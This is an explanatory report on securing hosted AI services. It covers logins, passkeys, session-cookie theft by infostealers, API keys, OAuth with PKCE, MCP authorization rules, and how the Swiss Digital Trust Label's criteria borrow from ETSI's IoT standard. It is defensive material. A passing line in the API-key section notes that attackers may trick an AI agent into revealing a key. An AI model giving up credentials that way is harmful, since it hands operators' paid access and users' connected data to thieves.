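# Cybersecurity of AI Services: Authentication, Set-up and Updates, and How They Are Certified

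## What an AI service consists of and what the three controls require

An AI service is a model together with the software, servers, data connections and accounts through which people or programs use it. Examples include a public chatbot, a search assistant inside a bank, and a programming interface on which other companies build products. Like any other online service, it has to check who is using it, and its staff have to set it up without leaving openings for attackers and update it without letting in altered software or an altered model. Engineers developed these three controls long before AI services existed, so many of the rules about them come from other fields and fit AI services only in part.

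The developer creates or adapts the model or AI system, and the system operator deploys and maintains it. One company can do both, but often an operator rents a model from a developer and builds its own application around it, so neither controls the whole service.

### One request, from login to log

Suppose that a claims handler at an insurance company asks an AI assistant to summarise a customer's file and draft a reply.

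The handler first logs in to a user account, for example by typing a password and then confirming the login on a phone. This step is authentication, which means checking the identity of a person or program. Anything a person or program presents to authenticate, such as a password, key or token, is called a credential.

The application, here a page in the handler's browser and the software behind it, takes the question and adds the operator's standing instructions for the model. It sends the combined text to a programming interface (API), the address at which one program can call another. The API has to authenticate the application, just as the application authenticated the handler, so the application needs its own credential, usually a secret key. Anyone who copies the key can use the model at the operator's expense.

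The model server sits behind the API. It holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and uses them to compute answers. The update control matters most here because the weights, the program that runs them and the libraries it depends on all arrive as files, and one altered file can affect every answer the service gives. Set-up also matters because a stranger can bypass the login if the operator leaves the server open to the internet. The server should accept requests only through the API.

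To write the summary, the model needs the customer's file. It produces a request to search the claims database, and other software carries out the search and returns the result. The database is a connected tool, and access to it requires authorization, which means deciding what an authenticated person or program may do. For example, the handler may be allowed to open files from one region but not the medical reports of another department. The assistant should have no wider access while it works for this handler. If it connects to the database with an account that can read everything, authenticating the handler does little to protect the medical reports.

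Finally, the service logs the question, the answer, the database search and any errors. These logs help the operator reconstruct a break-in. They also contain the customer's data, so they need a login and a careful set-up as much as the database does.

### Hashes and signatures

Updates depend on two further tools. The first is a hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any size into 64 characters, and changing a single digit in a 40-gigabyte weights file produces a completely different result. An operator who downloads the weights can compute the hash and compare it with the one the developer published. A mismatch reveals a damaged download, but an attacker who controls the download page can avoid a mismatch by replacing both the file and the published hash.

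A digital signature deals with this problem. The developer computes the file's hash and uses a private key, which only the developer holds, to turn it into a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature belongs to the file. An attacker who swaps the file cannot produce a valid signature without the private key, so the check is reliable only while that key stays secret. A valid signature shows who approved the file and that it has not changed since, but the developer may still have signed a flawed model.

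### The Swiss Digital Trust Label

The Digital Trust Label, a Swiss certification mark, is one attempt to write down these controls for digital services in general, such as websites and apps. The Swiss Digital Initiative, a non-profit foundation in Geneva, created the label. According to EPFL's *A label for digital responsibility*, the association digitalswitzerland founded the initiative in 2020 under the patronage of a member of the Swiss government. EPFL, the federal institute of technology in Lausanne, led the work on the criteria. According to Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label*, seven organisations piloted the criteria, including the insurer AXA, IBM Switzerland and the canton of Vaud.

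The label launched in January 2022 with 35 criteria under four headings: security, data protection, reliability and fair user interaction. The first two services to receive it were the Electronic Seal from the telecoms company Swisscom and Magnum Go from the reinsurer Swiss Re (Zahn, 2022, *Launch of the Digital Trust Label*). A provider gets the label only after an outside audit. OECD's *Digital Trust Label*, an entry in a catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI, describes the label as covering AI applications, although the foundation did not write it specifically for AI. In January 2025 the foundation handed the label over to its auditing partner, the certification company SGS (SGS, 2025, *Starting the Next Chapter for the Digital Trust Label*).

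Version 3 of the Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria* (2024) took effect in June 2024 and has 43 criteria, eight more than before. One of the eight comes from splitting an old criterion about reporting vulnerabilities and data breaches. The other seven are new, and five of those explicitly mention AI systems.

Criteria 4 to 10 contain the three controls. In plain words, they require the following:

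- **Criterion 4, passwords.** The provider needs a state-of-the-art password policy and best-practice authentication, with no passwords written into the software. Brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries one password after another, must not be feasible.
- **Criterion 5, guidance.** Users must be able to find and understand instructions for secure installation, configuration and updates. The provider revises them for each release where necessary and tells users about major changes.
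- **Criterion 6, secure updates.** The provider must be able to update every software component securely and must have a way to verify security updates.
- **Criterion 7, timely updates.** Updates must be timely, and fixes for critical vulnerabilities must come as soon as possible.
- **Criterion 8, no hard-coded secrets.** The source code must contain no critical security parameters. These are secrets or security settings whose exposure or alteration would break a protection, such as a signing key.
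- **Criterion 9, unique secrets.** The critical security parameters that protect updates and communication must be unique to the service, and the provider must guard them against disclosure and tampering.
- **Criterion 10, managed secrets.** The provider must follow secure processes for handling all such parameters. In practice that means controlling how staff create, store, replace and retire them.

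Several of these are imprecise. Criterion 7 gives no number of days, even though criterion 12 sets a 72-hour limit for telling the authorities about a critical vulnerability that the provider has not corrected. Swiss Digital Initiative's *Report Co-Development Process*, which covers interviews, a survey and a workshop from 2020, records that almost all survey respondents wanted more precise wording in the drafts. "Best practice" was one of the phrases they found ambiguous. Some preferred "state of the art" because it usually implies a higher standard than an industry's common practice. One participant objected to any mention of passwords, calling them outdated and inherently insecure, and suggested writing "authentication" instead. Gädig (2021), in *Update and Next Steps*, listed requests for a glossary defining "best practice" and "state of the art". Criterion 4 still uses both phrases and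 still starts from passwords.

The 2024 revision did not change any of this. Criteria 4 to 10 are word for word the same as in the earlier 35-criterion catalogue, Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Criteria*. The revision added AI wording to nearby criteria. Criterion 2, on stored data, now covers data from the whole life of an AI system. Criterion 11, on finding and fixing vulnerabilities, now mentions "model or prompt hacking", and a new criterion 14 requires legal and technical restrictions on AI systems. The foundation may have judged that logins, updates and secrets work the same way with or without a model. That is largely true for logins by people, but less clear for updates.

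### An older text about household devices

Criteria 6 to 10 closely resemble EN 303 645, a baseline standard for consumer devices that connect to the internet, such as baby monitors, door locks, televisions and fridges. ETSI, a European standards organisation, published it in June 2020. According to ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things* (2020), the baseline is meant to stop elementary attacks on basic design weaknesses, such as passwords that anyone can guess, and does not focus on prolonged or sophisticated attacks.

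| Label criterion | Closest ETSI provision | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 6, secure and verified updates | 5.3-1, 5.3-9, 5.3-10 | ETSI only recommends that every component be updatable; the label requires it |
| 7, timely updates | 5.3-8 | The label adds a sentence about critical vulnerabilities |
| 8, no hard-coded secrets | 5.4-3 | "Device software" becomes "service software" |
| 9, unique secrets | 5.4-4 | "Unique per device" becomes "unique per service"; a general duty to protect the secrets replaces a rule about how to generate them |
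| 10, managed secrets | 5.5-8 | "Manufacturer" becomes "service provider", and "device" becomes "service" |

The label's wording here very probably comes from the ETSI standard or a closely related document. Criterion 8 differs from its counterpart by a single word. Criterion 9 is stronger evidence, because it refers to protecting communication with "associated service software". In the ETSI standard, associated services are the apps and cloud systems that accompany a device. In a rule about a service with no device, it is hard to say what the service is associated with. The extra sentence in criterion 7 uses the word "must", which ETSI's drafting rules forbid except in direct citation, so that sentence at least looks like the label's own addition.

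The borrowing is an inference, because the criteria catalogue does not mention ETSI. A one-page summary from Swiss Digital Initiative in 2022 lists ISO standards and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as examples of what the label builds on. The foundation gave the same two sources to ThePrint, an Indian news outlet. Criteria 4 and 5 also resemble parts of the ETSI text, on brute-force attacks and on guidance for secure set-up, but less closely.

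### From a device to a hosted model

Borrowing from a good baseline is sensible, but these rules originally covered a different part of the system. The 2020 edition of the ETSI standard excludes associated services, such as the cloud system behind a smart speaker. A hosted AI model is much more like that cloud system than the speaker. The scope statement of the 2024 edition, ETSI's *Cyber Security for Consumer Internet of Things*, no longer has this exclusion, but its requirements still address the device.

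Changing "unique per device" to "unique per service" can weaken the rule. If a manufacturer sells a million cameras, each with its own secret key, a thief who takes one apart learns only that camera's key, whereas a shared key would open all of them. ETSI itself gives this reason, noting that disclosure of a global secret can enable attacks on a wide scale. But a hosted service may have a million customers, and a key that is "unique per service" can still protect all of them, so the rule no longer limits the damage from a leak in the same way. Security then depends largely on the second half of criterion 9, the duty to guard the key, and on criterion 10.

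Criterion 9 also has limited bearing on update checks. ETSI distinguishes secret critical security parameters from public ones, which anyone may know but nobody may alter. The key that checks an update's signature is public, and ETSI notes that it can be the same on every device. A service that verifies its updates with ordinary digital signatures therefore has no secret on its servers for this purpose. The secret is the private key, which is held by whoever signs the updates. If the model is rented, the signer may be another company.

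Updates also work differently for hosted models than for devices. The owner of a device can often see that an update is waiting, and ETSI recommends that the owner be able to postpone it or switch automatic updates off. The operator of a hosted model replaces files on its own servers. The user installs nothing, usually cannot refuse the update, and may not know anything has changed. A participant in the 2020 consultation pointed out that users find it hard to identify which version they are using because they get access to the software without getting the software itself. Criterion 5, with its guidance on installation, suits a company that installs an AI system on its own machines better than it suits someone who opens a chatbot in a browser.

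Criterion 6 covers "all software components", but it is unclear whether that includes model weights, which are a file of numbers, or the standing instructions that the application adds to each request. An attacker who replaces the weights can change how the service behaves without changing any code. A cautious auditor would include the weights, but the text does not require this. ETSI later wrote a separate standard for AI systems, EN 304 223.

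Suppliers add a further difficulty. The 2020 consultation report noted that providers often outsource encryption, maintenance or authentication, and that it was unclear whether the security rules applied to those third parties. An operator that rents its AI model outsources far more than these functions.

ETSI had to allow exceptions for devices with small batteries or weak processors, which may be unable to limit login attempts or install updates. Servers do not have these limitations, and the label does not include such exceptions. The rule against hard-coded secrets also suits AI services. ETSI's explanation of it mentions API keys that give access to sensitive functions of a remote service, which include the key an application uses to call a model.

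### Requirement, measure and evidence

A requirement states what must be true, a measure is what the provider does to make it true, and evidence lets someone else check whether it is. People easily confuse the three, which causes a good deal of misunderstanding about security certificates.

Protection against password guessing is a simple example. The ETSI standard requires that devices make brute-force attacks over a network impracticable. It leaves the method to manufacturers, but suggests limiting the number of attempts within a certain time, increasing the delay between attempts, or locking the account after several failures. Evidence would be a test record showing that the account locked after a tester repeatedly entered wrong passwords. A written policy that accounts lock after ten failures is weaker evidence, since it shows what the provider intends but not whether the login page does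 it.

The ETSI standard includes a form that separates the first two. For each provision, the manufacturer enters whether the product supports it and, in another column, which measures achieve this. A completed form is useful to an assessor, but it is still the manufacturer's own account. The 2024 edition sets requirements but does not define a method of testing or certification. A companion specification, TS 103 701, does this, and ETSI's *Consumer IoT Security* explains that it contains assessments for the existing provisions and adds no new ones. The 2024 edition also warns that some ways of meeting a requirement can make compliance very difficult, or even impossible, to demonstrate under certain test regimes.

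The label's criteria raise the same problem. The consultants who ran the 2020 consultation concluded that a few criteria allow a yes or no answer, while most need careful evaluation by audit specialists against standards that keep changing. For a hosted model, outsiders also cannot get much of the evidence. A laboratory can buy a smart lock and take it apart. It can similarly test the login page of an AI service, but it needs access to the operator's systems and records to learn whether the servers check a signature before they load new weights.

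## How people log in to AI services

The claims handler in the earlier example logged in with a password and a phone. A thief who gets through the same login can do whatever the handler can, and AI accounts often let their users do a lot.

The most obvious loss from a stolen account is its stored conversations. The security company Group-IB warned, in research covered by TechTarget's *ChatGPT users at risk for credential theft*, that ChatGPT keeps past questions and answers by default, so each account can expose whatever its owner has typed. It can also expose uploaded contracts, spreadsheets and source code. Ryan Anschutz, who leads IBM's incident response team in North America, told IT Brew (2026) that an intruder can stay in a chatbot account and watch what a company is developing, much as thieves have long done with business email.

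Many accounts also connect to other services. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026), a ChatGPT account can "sit at the center of connected tools and workflows". If the owner has connected a mailbox or cloud storage, the thief can ask the assistant to search it. An agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions, may also be able to send emails or change files. In February 2026, malware stole configuration files, keys and memory logs from users of OpenClaw, a popular AI assistant, according to the OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents.

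Finally, AI usage costs money, so thieves steal and resell it. The security company Mandiant and Google's threat researchers have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, according to Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026). InternetUA's *Пароль більше не потрібен* (2026) repeats an estimate by another security company, Sysdig, that stolen access to Claude could cost about $46,000 a day in the worst case. Bills this large mostly affect companies. Personal accounts have lower limits, but a thief who takes over one with a saved payment card can buy extra usage on it, according to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*.

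### How a password login works

A well-built service does not store its users' passwords. When someone chooses a password, the server adds a salt, a random value that differs from account to account, computes a hash of the two together, and stores only the salt and the hash. SHA-256, the method described earlier for checking files, is a poor choice for passwords because it is fast, which lets a thief who steals the database test guesses quickly. Password hashing methods are deliberately slow. Because of the salt, two people with the same password have different hashes, so the thief has to attack each account separately.

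At login, the browser sends the password over an encrypted connection. The server repeats the computation with the stored salt and compares the results. If they differ, the server counts the failure and may delay or block further attempts. If they match, it creates a random session secret and sends it to the browser. The browser usually keeps the secret as a cookie, a small piece of data that it returns with every later request, so the user does not have to type the password on every click. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without the password.

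The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes some of the most detailed rules for all this in SP 800-63B. Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Identity Guidelines*, wrote its fourth and current revision. NIST writes for US government services, and a private AI company does not have to follow its guidelines, but they give a concrete meaning to phrases such as "state of the art". The password rules are in a chapter called NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*:

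- A password must have at least 15 characters if it is the only thing protecting the account, or at least 8 if the login also requires a second factor.
- The service must not demand mixtures of letters, digits and symbols.
- It must not make users change passwords periodically, but must force a change if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password.
- It must compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised ones, and explain any rejection.
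- It must allow no more than 100 consecutive failed attempts on an account before disabling that way of logging in. It may set a lower limit.

Many offices still break two of these NIST rules, for example by making staff choose a new password every 90 days with at least one capital letter and one symbol. It is unclear from the wording of criterion 4 of the Swiss label whether such a policy would pass.

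### Is guessing "not feasible"?

Whether a service meets the label's rule on brute-force attacks depends on whether the attacker wants one particular account or any account.

Suppose first that the attacker wants one account, whose password is 8 random characters drawn from 26 letters and 10 digits. There are 36^8 such passwords, or about 2.8 trillion. If the service allows 100 guesses, the attacker's chance of success is about 1 in 28 billion, so guessing is not feasible in this case.

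Now suppose the attacker has a list of a million accounts and wants to get into any of them. The attacker tries one common password once on each account. Assume for illustration that 0.1% of users chose that password, though the true share depends on the service and its blocklist.

| | One account | One million accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords | Random, 8 characters | Chosen by users |
| Guesses per account | 100 | 1 |
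| Expected number of accounts opened | About 0.00000000004 | 1,000 |
| Most failures on any one account | 100 | 1 |

The second attack, known as password spraying, opens about a thousand accounts without coming near the limit on any of them. Lowering the limit to five attempts would make no difference. The blocklist helps far more, because it stops users from choosing the common password. If the most popular password that gets past the blocklist belongs to one user in a million, a round of guesses opens about one account instead of a thousand. NIST says the blocklist should be long enough to exclude the passwords an attacker would be likely to guess before reaching the limit.

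Attempt limits also do nothing once a thief has copied the password database, because the thief can then test guesses on other computers. If those computers could compute ten billion fast hashes a second, they would get through all 2.8 trillion passwords in under five minutes. If a slower hashing method held them to 10,000 guesses a second, the same search would take about nine years. These speeds are also only illustrative. A longer random password helps even more. At the faster speed, trying every 15-character password made from the same 36 symbols would take about 700,000 years.

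Limiting failed attempts and choosing a long, random password don't help if a thief already knows the password. People often use one password on several sites, and when one site leaks it, criminals try it on the others. Their first attempt is correct, so there are no failures to count. A blocklist that includes leaked passwords can catch some of these cases, but the service checks it only when someone sets or changes a password. The service won't notice a later leak unless it keeps looking for evidence of one.

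### One-time codes

Multi-factor login protects against stolen passwords by requiring something besides the password, usually a device. The most common version uses a six-digit code from an app. When the user sets it up, the app and the server store the same secret key. Each then computes a code from that key and the current time, so both get the same six digits without communicating. NIST requires the time value used to compute the code to change at least every two minutes, and the server must accept each code only once.

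There are only a million possible codes, so limiting attempts matters much more for a code than for a good password. A thief who has the password and gets 100 tries at the code has roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of guessing it. NIST chose the limit of 100 partly with this case in mind, weighing the risk of a lucky guess against the trouble of locking people out.

The main weakness of login codes is that people can type them into the wrong page. In a phishing attack, the victim enters a password and code on a fake site, and the attacker enters both on the real site before the code expires. *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes criminals doing this with a phishing platform that imitated AI advertising tools. The platform displayed a fake login window inside the web page that looked like a separate browser window, and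 human operators ran the attack. NIST does not count codes that users type in by hand as resistant to phishing, because nothing ties the code to the site the user meant to reach.

With text message codes, an attacker may also be able to take over the phone number. NIST still permits these codes, but a service that uses them must offer an alternative and plan for when they are no longer acceptable. According to Entra Diff's *Week in brief* (2026), a digest of changes to Microsoft's login system for organisations, Microsoft announced that, because of fraud, it would stop free customers from using a text message as their first login step in August 2026. Text messages remained available as a second factor.

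Some services send a prompt to the user's phone instead. Attackers who have the password can trigger prompts repeatedly until the user approves one to make the prompts stop. NIST therefore no longer accepts a plain "approve" button and requires the user to transfer a code from one device to the other.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. When the user registers one, the phone or laptop creates a private key and a public key for that one site. It keeps the private key and sends the public key to the service, which saves it with the account.

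At the next login, the server sends a challenge, a random value that it has not used before. The user unlocks the private key with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device signs the challenge. The server then checks the signature with the public key, much as an operator checks the signature on an update. Because each challenge is new, an attacker cannot record one login and replay it later. A thief who steals the server's database gets only public keys, which cannot be used to log in. The secrets behind six-digit codes are more exposed to such a theft, because the server has to keep a copy of each one.

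Phishing fails against passkeys because each passkey belongs to a particular site's address. Suppose a user follows a link to a perfect copy of a login page at a slightly different address. The attacker fetches a genuine challenge from the real service and passes it on, but the browser looks for a passkey that belongs to the address it is visiting and finds none. This works even if the user notices nothing, which is essential because NIST defines phishing resistance as protection that does not rely on the user's vigilance.

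Some passkeys stay on a single device, such as a small hardware key that plugs into a laptop. Others synchronise through a cloud account, so the owner can use them on a new phone, but their security then depends partly on that account. NIST accepts synchronised passkeys except at the highest of its three security levels.

Adding a passkey does not help much if the old login methods still work, because a phishing page can ask for the password and a text-message code instead.

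### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer

Both large AI companies in this comparison publish their login options, and the two have made quite different choices.

| | Login | Second factor | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary account | Password, passkey, or an account with another company | Optional: app code, phone prompt, SMS or WhatsApp code, or passkey | Email or SMS; a support check if the second factor is lost |
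| ChatGPT, Advanced Account Security | Passkey or hardware key only | No separate code | Backup passkeys, hardware keys or recovery keys |
| Claude | Google account, or an emailed link or code | Depends on the Google account or mailbox | Depends on the Google account or mailbox |

OpenAI's ordinary accounts offer a wide choice of second factors, and OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)* explains that the login page suggests the most secure one first. But users can still pick any method they have enabled, so an account with both a passkey and text messages enabled can still be accessed using the weaker text-message option. Administrators can't require everyone in a ChatGPT workspace to turn on a second factor. An employer that wants this has to make staff sign in through its own company login, where it can set the rules.

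Advanced Account Security, which OpenAI introduced in April 2026, removes weaker ways to log in by disabling passwords. It is optional for most people, but since June 2026 OpenAI has required it for individuals in a programme that gives vetted security researchers access to its most capable and permissive models for cybersecurity. Organisations in the programme can instead attest that their own login resists phishing.

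Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, has no passwords of its own. According to Anthropic's *Log in to your Claude account*, users either continue with a Google account or request a login link by email. If they open the link on a different device, they get a code to enter on the first one. This removes several of the problems above, since there is no Claude password to guess, reuse or leak. It also makes the account about as safe as the user's mailbox, which a passkey protects better than an old, reused password.

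The Claude login is hard to judge against criterion 4 because most of the criterion concerns passwords, so an auditor must rely almost entirely on the phrase "best practice authentication". NIST bars sending login codes by email, but Anthropic does not have to follow NIST, and many other services send login links. Two competent auditors could reasonably disagree about whether the login meets the criterion.

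Elsewhere, the label requires two-factor authentication for billing and payment, where relevant (criterion 29 of the Swiss Digital Initiative's catalogue). This could be useful for an AI service, since a second check at purchase would stop some intruders from buying extra usage with a saved card.

### Account recovery

People lose phones and forget passwords, so every service needs a way to let them back in, which attackers can also use. If a service protects its login with a passkey but resets the account for anyone who can read the owner's email, an attacker will try to break into the email account instead.

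NIST therefore sets separate rules for recovery. A service can give the user a long random recovery code to print and keep, or send a short code to an address it has already verified. NIST allows email for recovery codes but not for ordinary logins. As a safeguard, the service must send a notification of every recovery, so that the real owner can object. If the notification would go only to the address that received the recovery code, the service must also write to a postal address, in case a thief controls the first one. NIST also advises services to encourage users to set up at least two separate ways to log in, which makes recovery less common.

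OpenAI's two kinds of account show the trade-off between easy recovery and security. Someone who loses every second factor on an ordinary account can contact support and go through a check that may take a few days, after which OpenAI emails them a one-time login. OpenAI will do this only once. Under Advanced Account Security, support staff cannot restore access for a user who loses every passkey, hardware key and recovery key. This protects better against a thief who tries to deceive support staff, but people who are careless with a recovery key risk losing their accounts, which is probably a good reason to keep the setting optional.

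### Stolen sessions and infected devices

The methods described so far protect only the login itself. Afterwards the browser holds a session cookie, which malware on the user's computer can copy. Programs that do this are called infostealers. They typically arrive with an unofficial download, collect saved passwords and cookies from the browser, and send them to the attacker.

In August 2026, Anthropic began signing users out of Claude after infostealer malware had stolen their login sessions. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions*, explained that two-factor login had not protected them because the attacker loads the stolen cookie into another browser, which the site treats as already logged in. A passkey would not have helped either. Anthropic ended the sessions, removed saved payment cards and refunded unauthorised charges. It said the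 malware was unrelated to Claude, and one affected user traced the infection to a pirated game.

The company told victims to remove the malware before securing their email account and changing saved passwords. The order matters because, as Engadget noted, the next login on an infected machine creates a new cookie that the same thief can steal. Even on a clean machine, changing the password may not be enough, because an intruder can remain in a session that is already open, as Antipov (2026) warned in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*. For example, turning on multi-factor login at OpenAI does not end existing sessions. The user has to choose "Log out of all devices" separately, which OpenAI says can take up to 30 minutes.

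Okta, which sells login security, examined a batch of data stolen by infostealers that criminals had released for free on the messaging service Telegram on August 2, 2026. The data covered 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries. Okta's researchers searched it for session tokens, the values that keep a user logged in, and checked how many had passed their expiry date.

| Provider | Unique tokens | Not yet expired | Machines |
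|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 (94%) | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 (71%) | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 (29%) | 404 |
| Cursor, a coding tool | 32 | 16 (50%) | 26 |

The researchers also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens in another format, most of them from OpenAI. Okta concludes that most of the machines held AI-related session tokens, but this depends on counting Google's. Google uses one login for all its services, so many of those users may never have opened its chatbot. Anthropic's tokens turned up on about 7% of the machines. An unexpired token may also be useless if the provider has cancelled it. The batch was a free sample from one source, so the percentages are weak evidence about infected computers in general. Still, this small sample contained hundreds of apparently usable AI sessions, which suggests that they are not hard to get.

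Other counts are larger, but they measure different things. Group-IB found more than 100,000 stolen ChatGPT accounts among logins from June 2022 to May 2023. OpenAI blamed malware on people's devices, not a breach of its own systems, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it's your fault your ChatGPT account got breached*. IBM counted 300,000 ChatGPT credentials taken by infostealers in 2025, a small number compared with the 800 million weekly users that IT Brew mentioned in the same report. In September 2026 the security company SOCRadar reported finding AI logins from about 80,000 organisations in infostealer data, according to Antipov.

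These figures do not establish a trend, because one counts accounts, another credentials and another organisations. Criminals also resell old data. CyberInsider reported that when one seller advertised a large set of OpenAI logins as the result of a breach, the security company KELA compared a sample with its records and found that every login in it had already appeared in infostealer data.

These counts also cannot show how much multi-factor login helps. Measuring that would require following similar accounts with and without a second factor over the same period. Changes in criminals' methods provide some indirect evidence. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes thieves moving from passwords to session tokens, cookies and recovery steps as multi-factor login and passkeys spread. This is a security vendor's interpretation, but it fits the newest malware. According to InternetUA,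 a program called Aoki, discovered in October 2026, sorts what it steals from ChatGPT, Claude and several coding tools into a folder named "AISessions".

Services can limit the damage by making sessions shorter, as OpenAI does under Advanced Account Security, or by ending a session when it suddenly appears on a different device or network. A newer method, Device-Bound Session Credentials, ties the session to a cryptographic key on the user's device, so a copied cookie does not work elsewhere. Chrome has supported it on Windows since version 145 in March 2026, but each website also has to add support on its servers, and Okta describes adoption as still early. The method would not stop malware that uses the session from the infected computer itself.

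## How programs and AI agents obtain access

The login methods in the last section require a person to type a password, read a code or unlock a passkey. Programs also have to log in, often with nobody present. In the insurance example, the application needs access to the model, and the assistant needs access to the claims database on the handler's behalf.

### API keys

An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a customer. The application sends the key with every request. The server finds the account the key belongs to, checks that account's permissions and charges the usage to it. The key is a bearer credential, which means that anyone with a copy can use it, because the server doesn't check which program sent it. The session cookies described earlier can be stolen and used in the same way, but an API key may keep working for years.

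Operators can reduce the damage from a stolen key by limiting its scope, setting an expiry date and rotating it. A scope limit restricts what the key can do, for example to calling only one model and spending at most $200 a month. An expiry date limits how long a thief can use the key. If a key lasts 90 days and a thief copies it at a random moment, the thief can use it for 45 days on average. Rotation means replacing the key regularly. The operator creates a new key, moves the application to it and then cancels the old one. This achieves little if the operator forgets to cancel the old key, or if the thief can copy the new one in the same way.

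The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) argues that API keys should count as deprecated technology. The group that wrote it, part of a non-profit that develops login standards, considers keys especially risky for AI agents because an attacker may be able to trick an agent into revealing one. It prefers short-lived credentials that a program obtains by proving its own identity. But in March 2026, according to the group, direct access to most language model APIs, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required a key. To keep keys away from its agents, an operator had to use a gateway that held the key and forwarded the agents' requests.

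### OAuth, step by step

An API key usually identifies a customer, such as the insurance company, so it works poorly when a program has to act for a particular user of another service. The user could give the program their password, but the program could then do everything the user can, and the user could stop it only by changing the password.

OAuth is a family of protocols that avoids this. The program that wants access is the client. An authorization server checks the user's identity and issues access tokens, which are usually short-lived credentials for stated actions at a stated service. Suppose the claims handler wants to connect the assistant to an online document store:

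1. The client creates a random secret called the verifier, *v*, and computes the challenge *c* = BASE64URL(SHA-256(*v*)). BASE64URL writes the hash in characters that are safe in a web address.
2. The client opens the handler's browser at the authorization server. It sends *c*, its own identifier, the permissions it wants, known as scopes, and a redirect address to which the browser should return.
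3. The handler logs in, perhaps with a passkey, and sees a consent page describing the request. The client never sees the handler's login credentials.
4. If the handler agrees, the authorization server sends the browser back to the redirect address with a one-time code.
5. The client sends the code and *v* directly to the authorization server.
6. The authorization server hashes *v* and compares the result with *c*. If they match, it issues an access token.
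7. The client includes the token in each request to the document store.

The steps involving *v* and *c* are an addition to OAuth called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). PKCE is needed because the code in step 4 passes through the browser, where other software on the computer may be able to intercept it. AI clients depend on PKCE more than a website with its own server does, because they often run on users' machines and cannot keep a permanent secret there.

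Here is an example with real values:

- *v* = `dBjftJeZ4CVP-mB92K27uhbUJU1p1r_wW1gFWFOEjXk`
- *c* = `E9Melhoa2OwvFrEMTHJguCMJeK1t8URWbuGJSstw-cM`

A thief who watches the browser sees *c* and the code, but not *v*. If the thief sends the code with an invented verifier, the verifier's hash will not match *c*, and the server will refuse to issue a token. Guessing *v* is hopeless because it contains 256 random bits, or about 10^77 possible values. Trying them all would take more than 10^59 years at ten billion guesses a second, the rate assumed earlier for stolen passwords.

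This protection disappears if the server accepts requests without a challenge, since it then has nothing to compare, or if it allows an older "plain" variant in which *c* is simply *v*. PKCE also protects only logins that the genuine client started. An attacker who starts a login and persuades someone else to complete it already knows *v*, because the attacker chose it. The main defence in that case is for the authorization server to send codes only to redirect addresses that belong to the genuine client.

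### Limits on tokens and clients

An access token is usually a bearer credential as well, so it should work with as few services as possible. Suppose the assistant also uses a translation service run by a dishonest company. If one token worked everywhere, the company could use the token it received to access the document store. To prevent this, the client names the intended service when it requests a token, and the authorization server records that service in the token. The document store then rejects any token issued for another service.

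The authorization server also needs a record of which redirect addresses belong to each client. Traditionally, a developer registers the client by hand. That is impractical for AI applications, which may connect to thousands of services whose operators have never heard of them. Dynamic Client Registration lets a program register itself, but if registration is open to everyone, an attacker can register too. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls the many anonymous clients that result a critical security flaw.

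A newer method, Client ID Metadata Documents, uses a web address as the client's identifier. The client's developer publishes a small file at that address with the client's name and permitted redirect addresses, and the authorization server fetches and checks it. This ties the client to whoever controls the web address, but it does not show that the client is trustworthy, because an attacker can publish a similar file at a different address and choose a reassuring name.

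The consent page should therefore show who is asking, what they want and where the code will go, but this helps only if the user reads it. South expects that as agents multiply, users will face thousands of these requests and start approving them by reflex.

### How MCP's access rules developed

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a standard way for AI applications to connect to external tools and data. An MCP server offers tools, such as a database search, and an MCP client inside the AI application calls them. Developers download the software kits for building clients and servers more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

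At first, most MCP servers ran on the user's own computer, where a login seemed less important. Remote servers need a login for the same reasons as any other online service, and the login rules changed quickly as remote servers spread. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the first four versions of the rules, and *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) lists the changes in the fifth.

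| Version | Main rules on access |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | No authentication requirement for remote servers |
| 26 March 2025 | OAuth 2.1 becomes the framework for logins over the web, with PKCE; automatic registration recommended |
| 18 June 2025 | Clients must request tokens for a particular server, and servers must check that tokens are meant for them |
| 25 November 2025 | Client ID Metadata Documents preferred; automatic registration kept mainly for compatibility |
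| 28 July 2026 | Clients must check who sent an authorization response; automatic registration deprecated |

The current Model Context Protocol (MCP) rules, set out in *Authorization*, still make authorization optional. A remote server that lets anyone use its tools can therefore comply with MCP. An auditor who objects needs another basis, such as the phrase "best practice authentication" in criterion 4 of the Swiss label. Web-based servers that do control access "should" follow the OAuth rules but are not required to, so one that uses static API keys does not strictly violate them.

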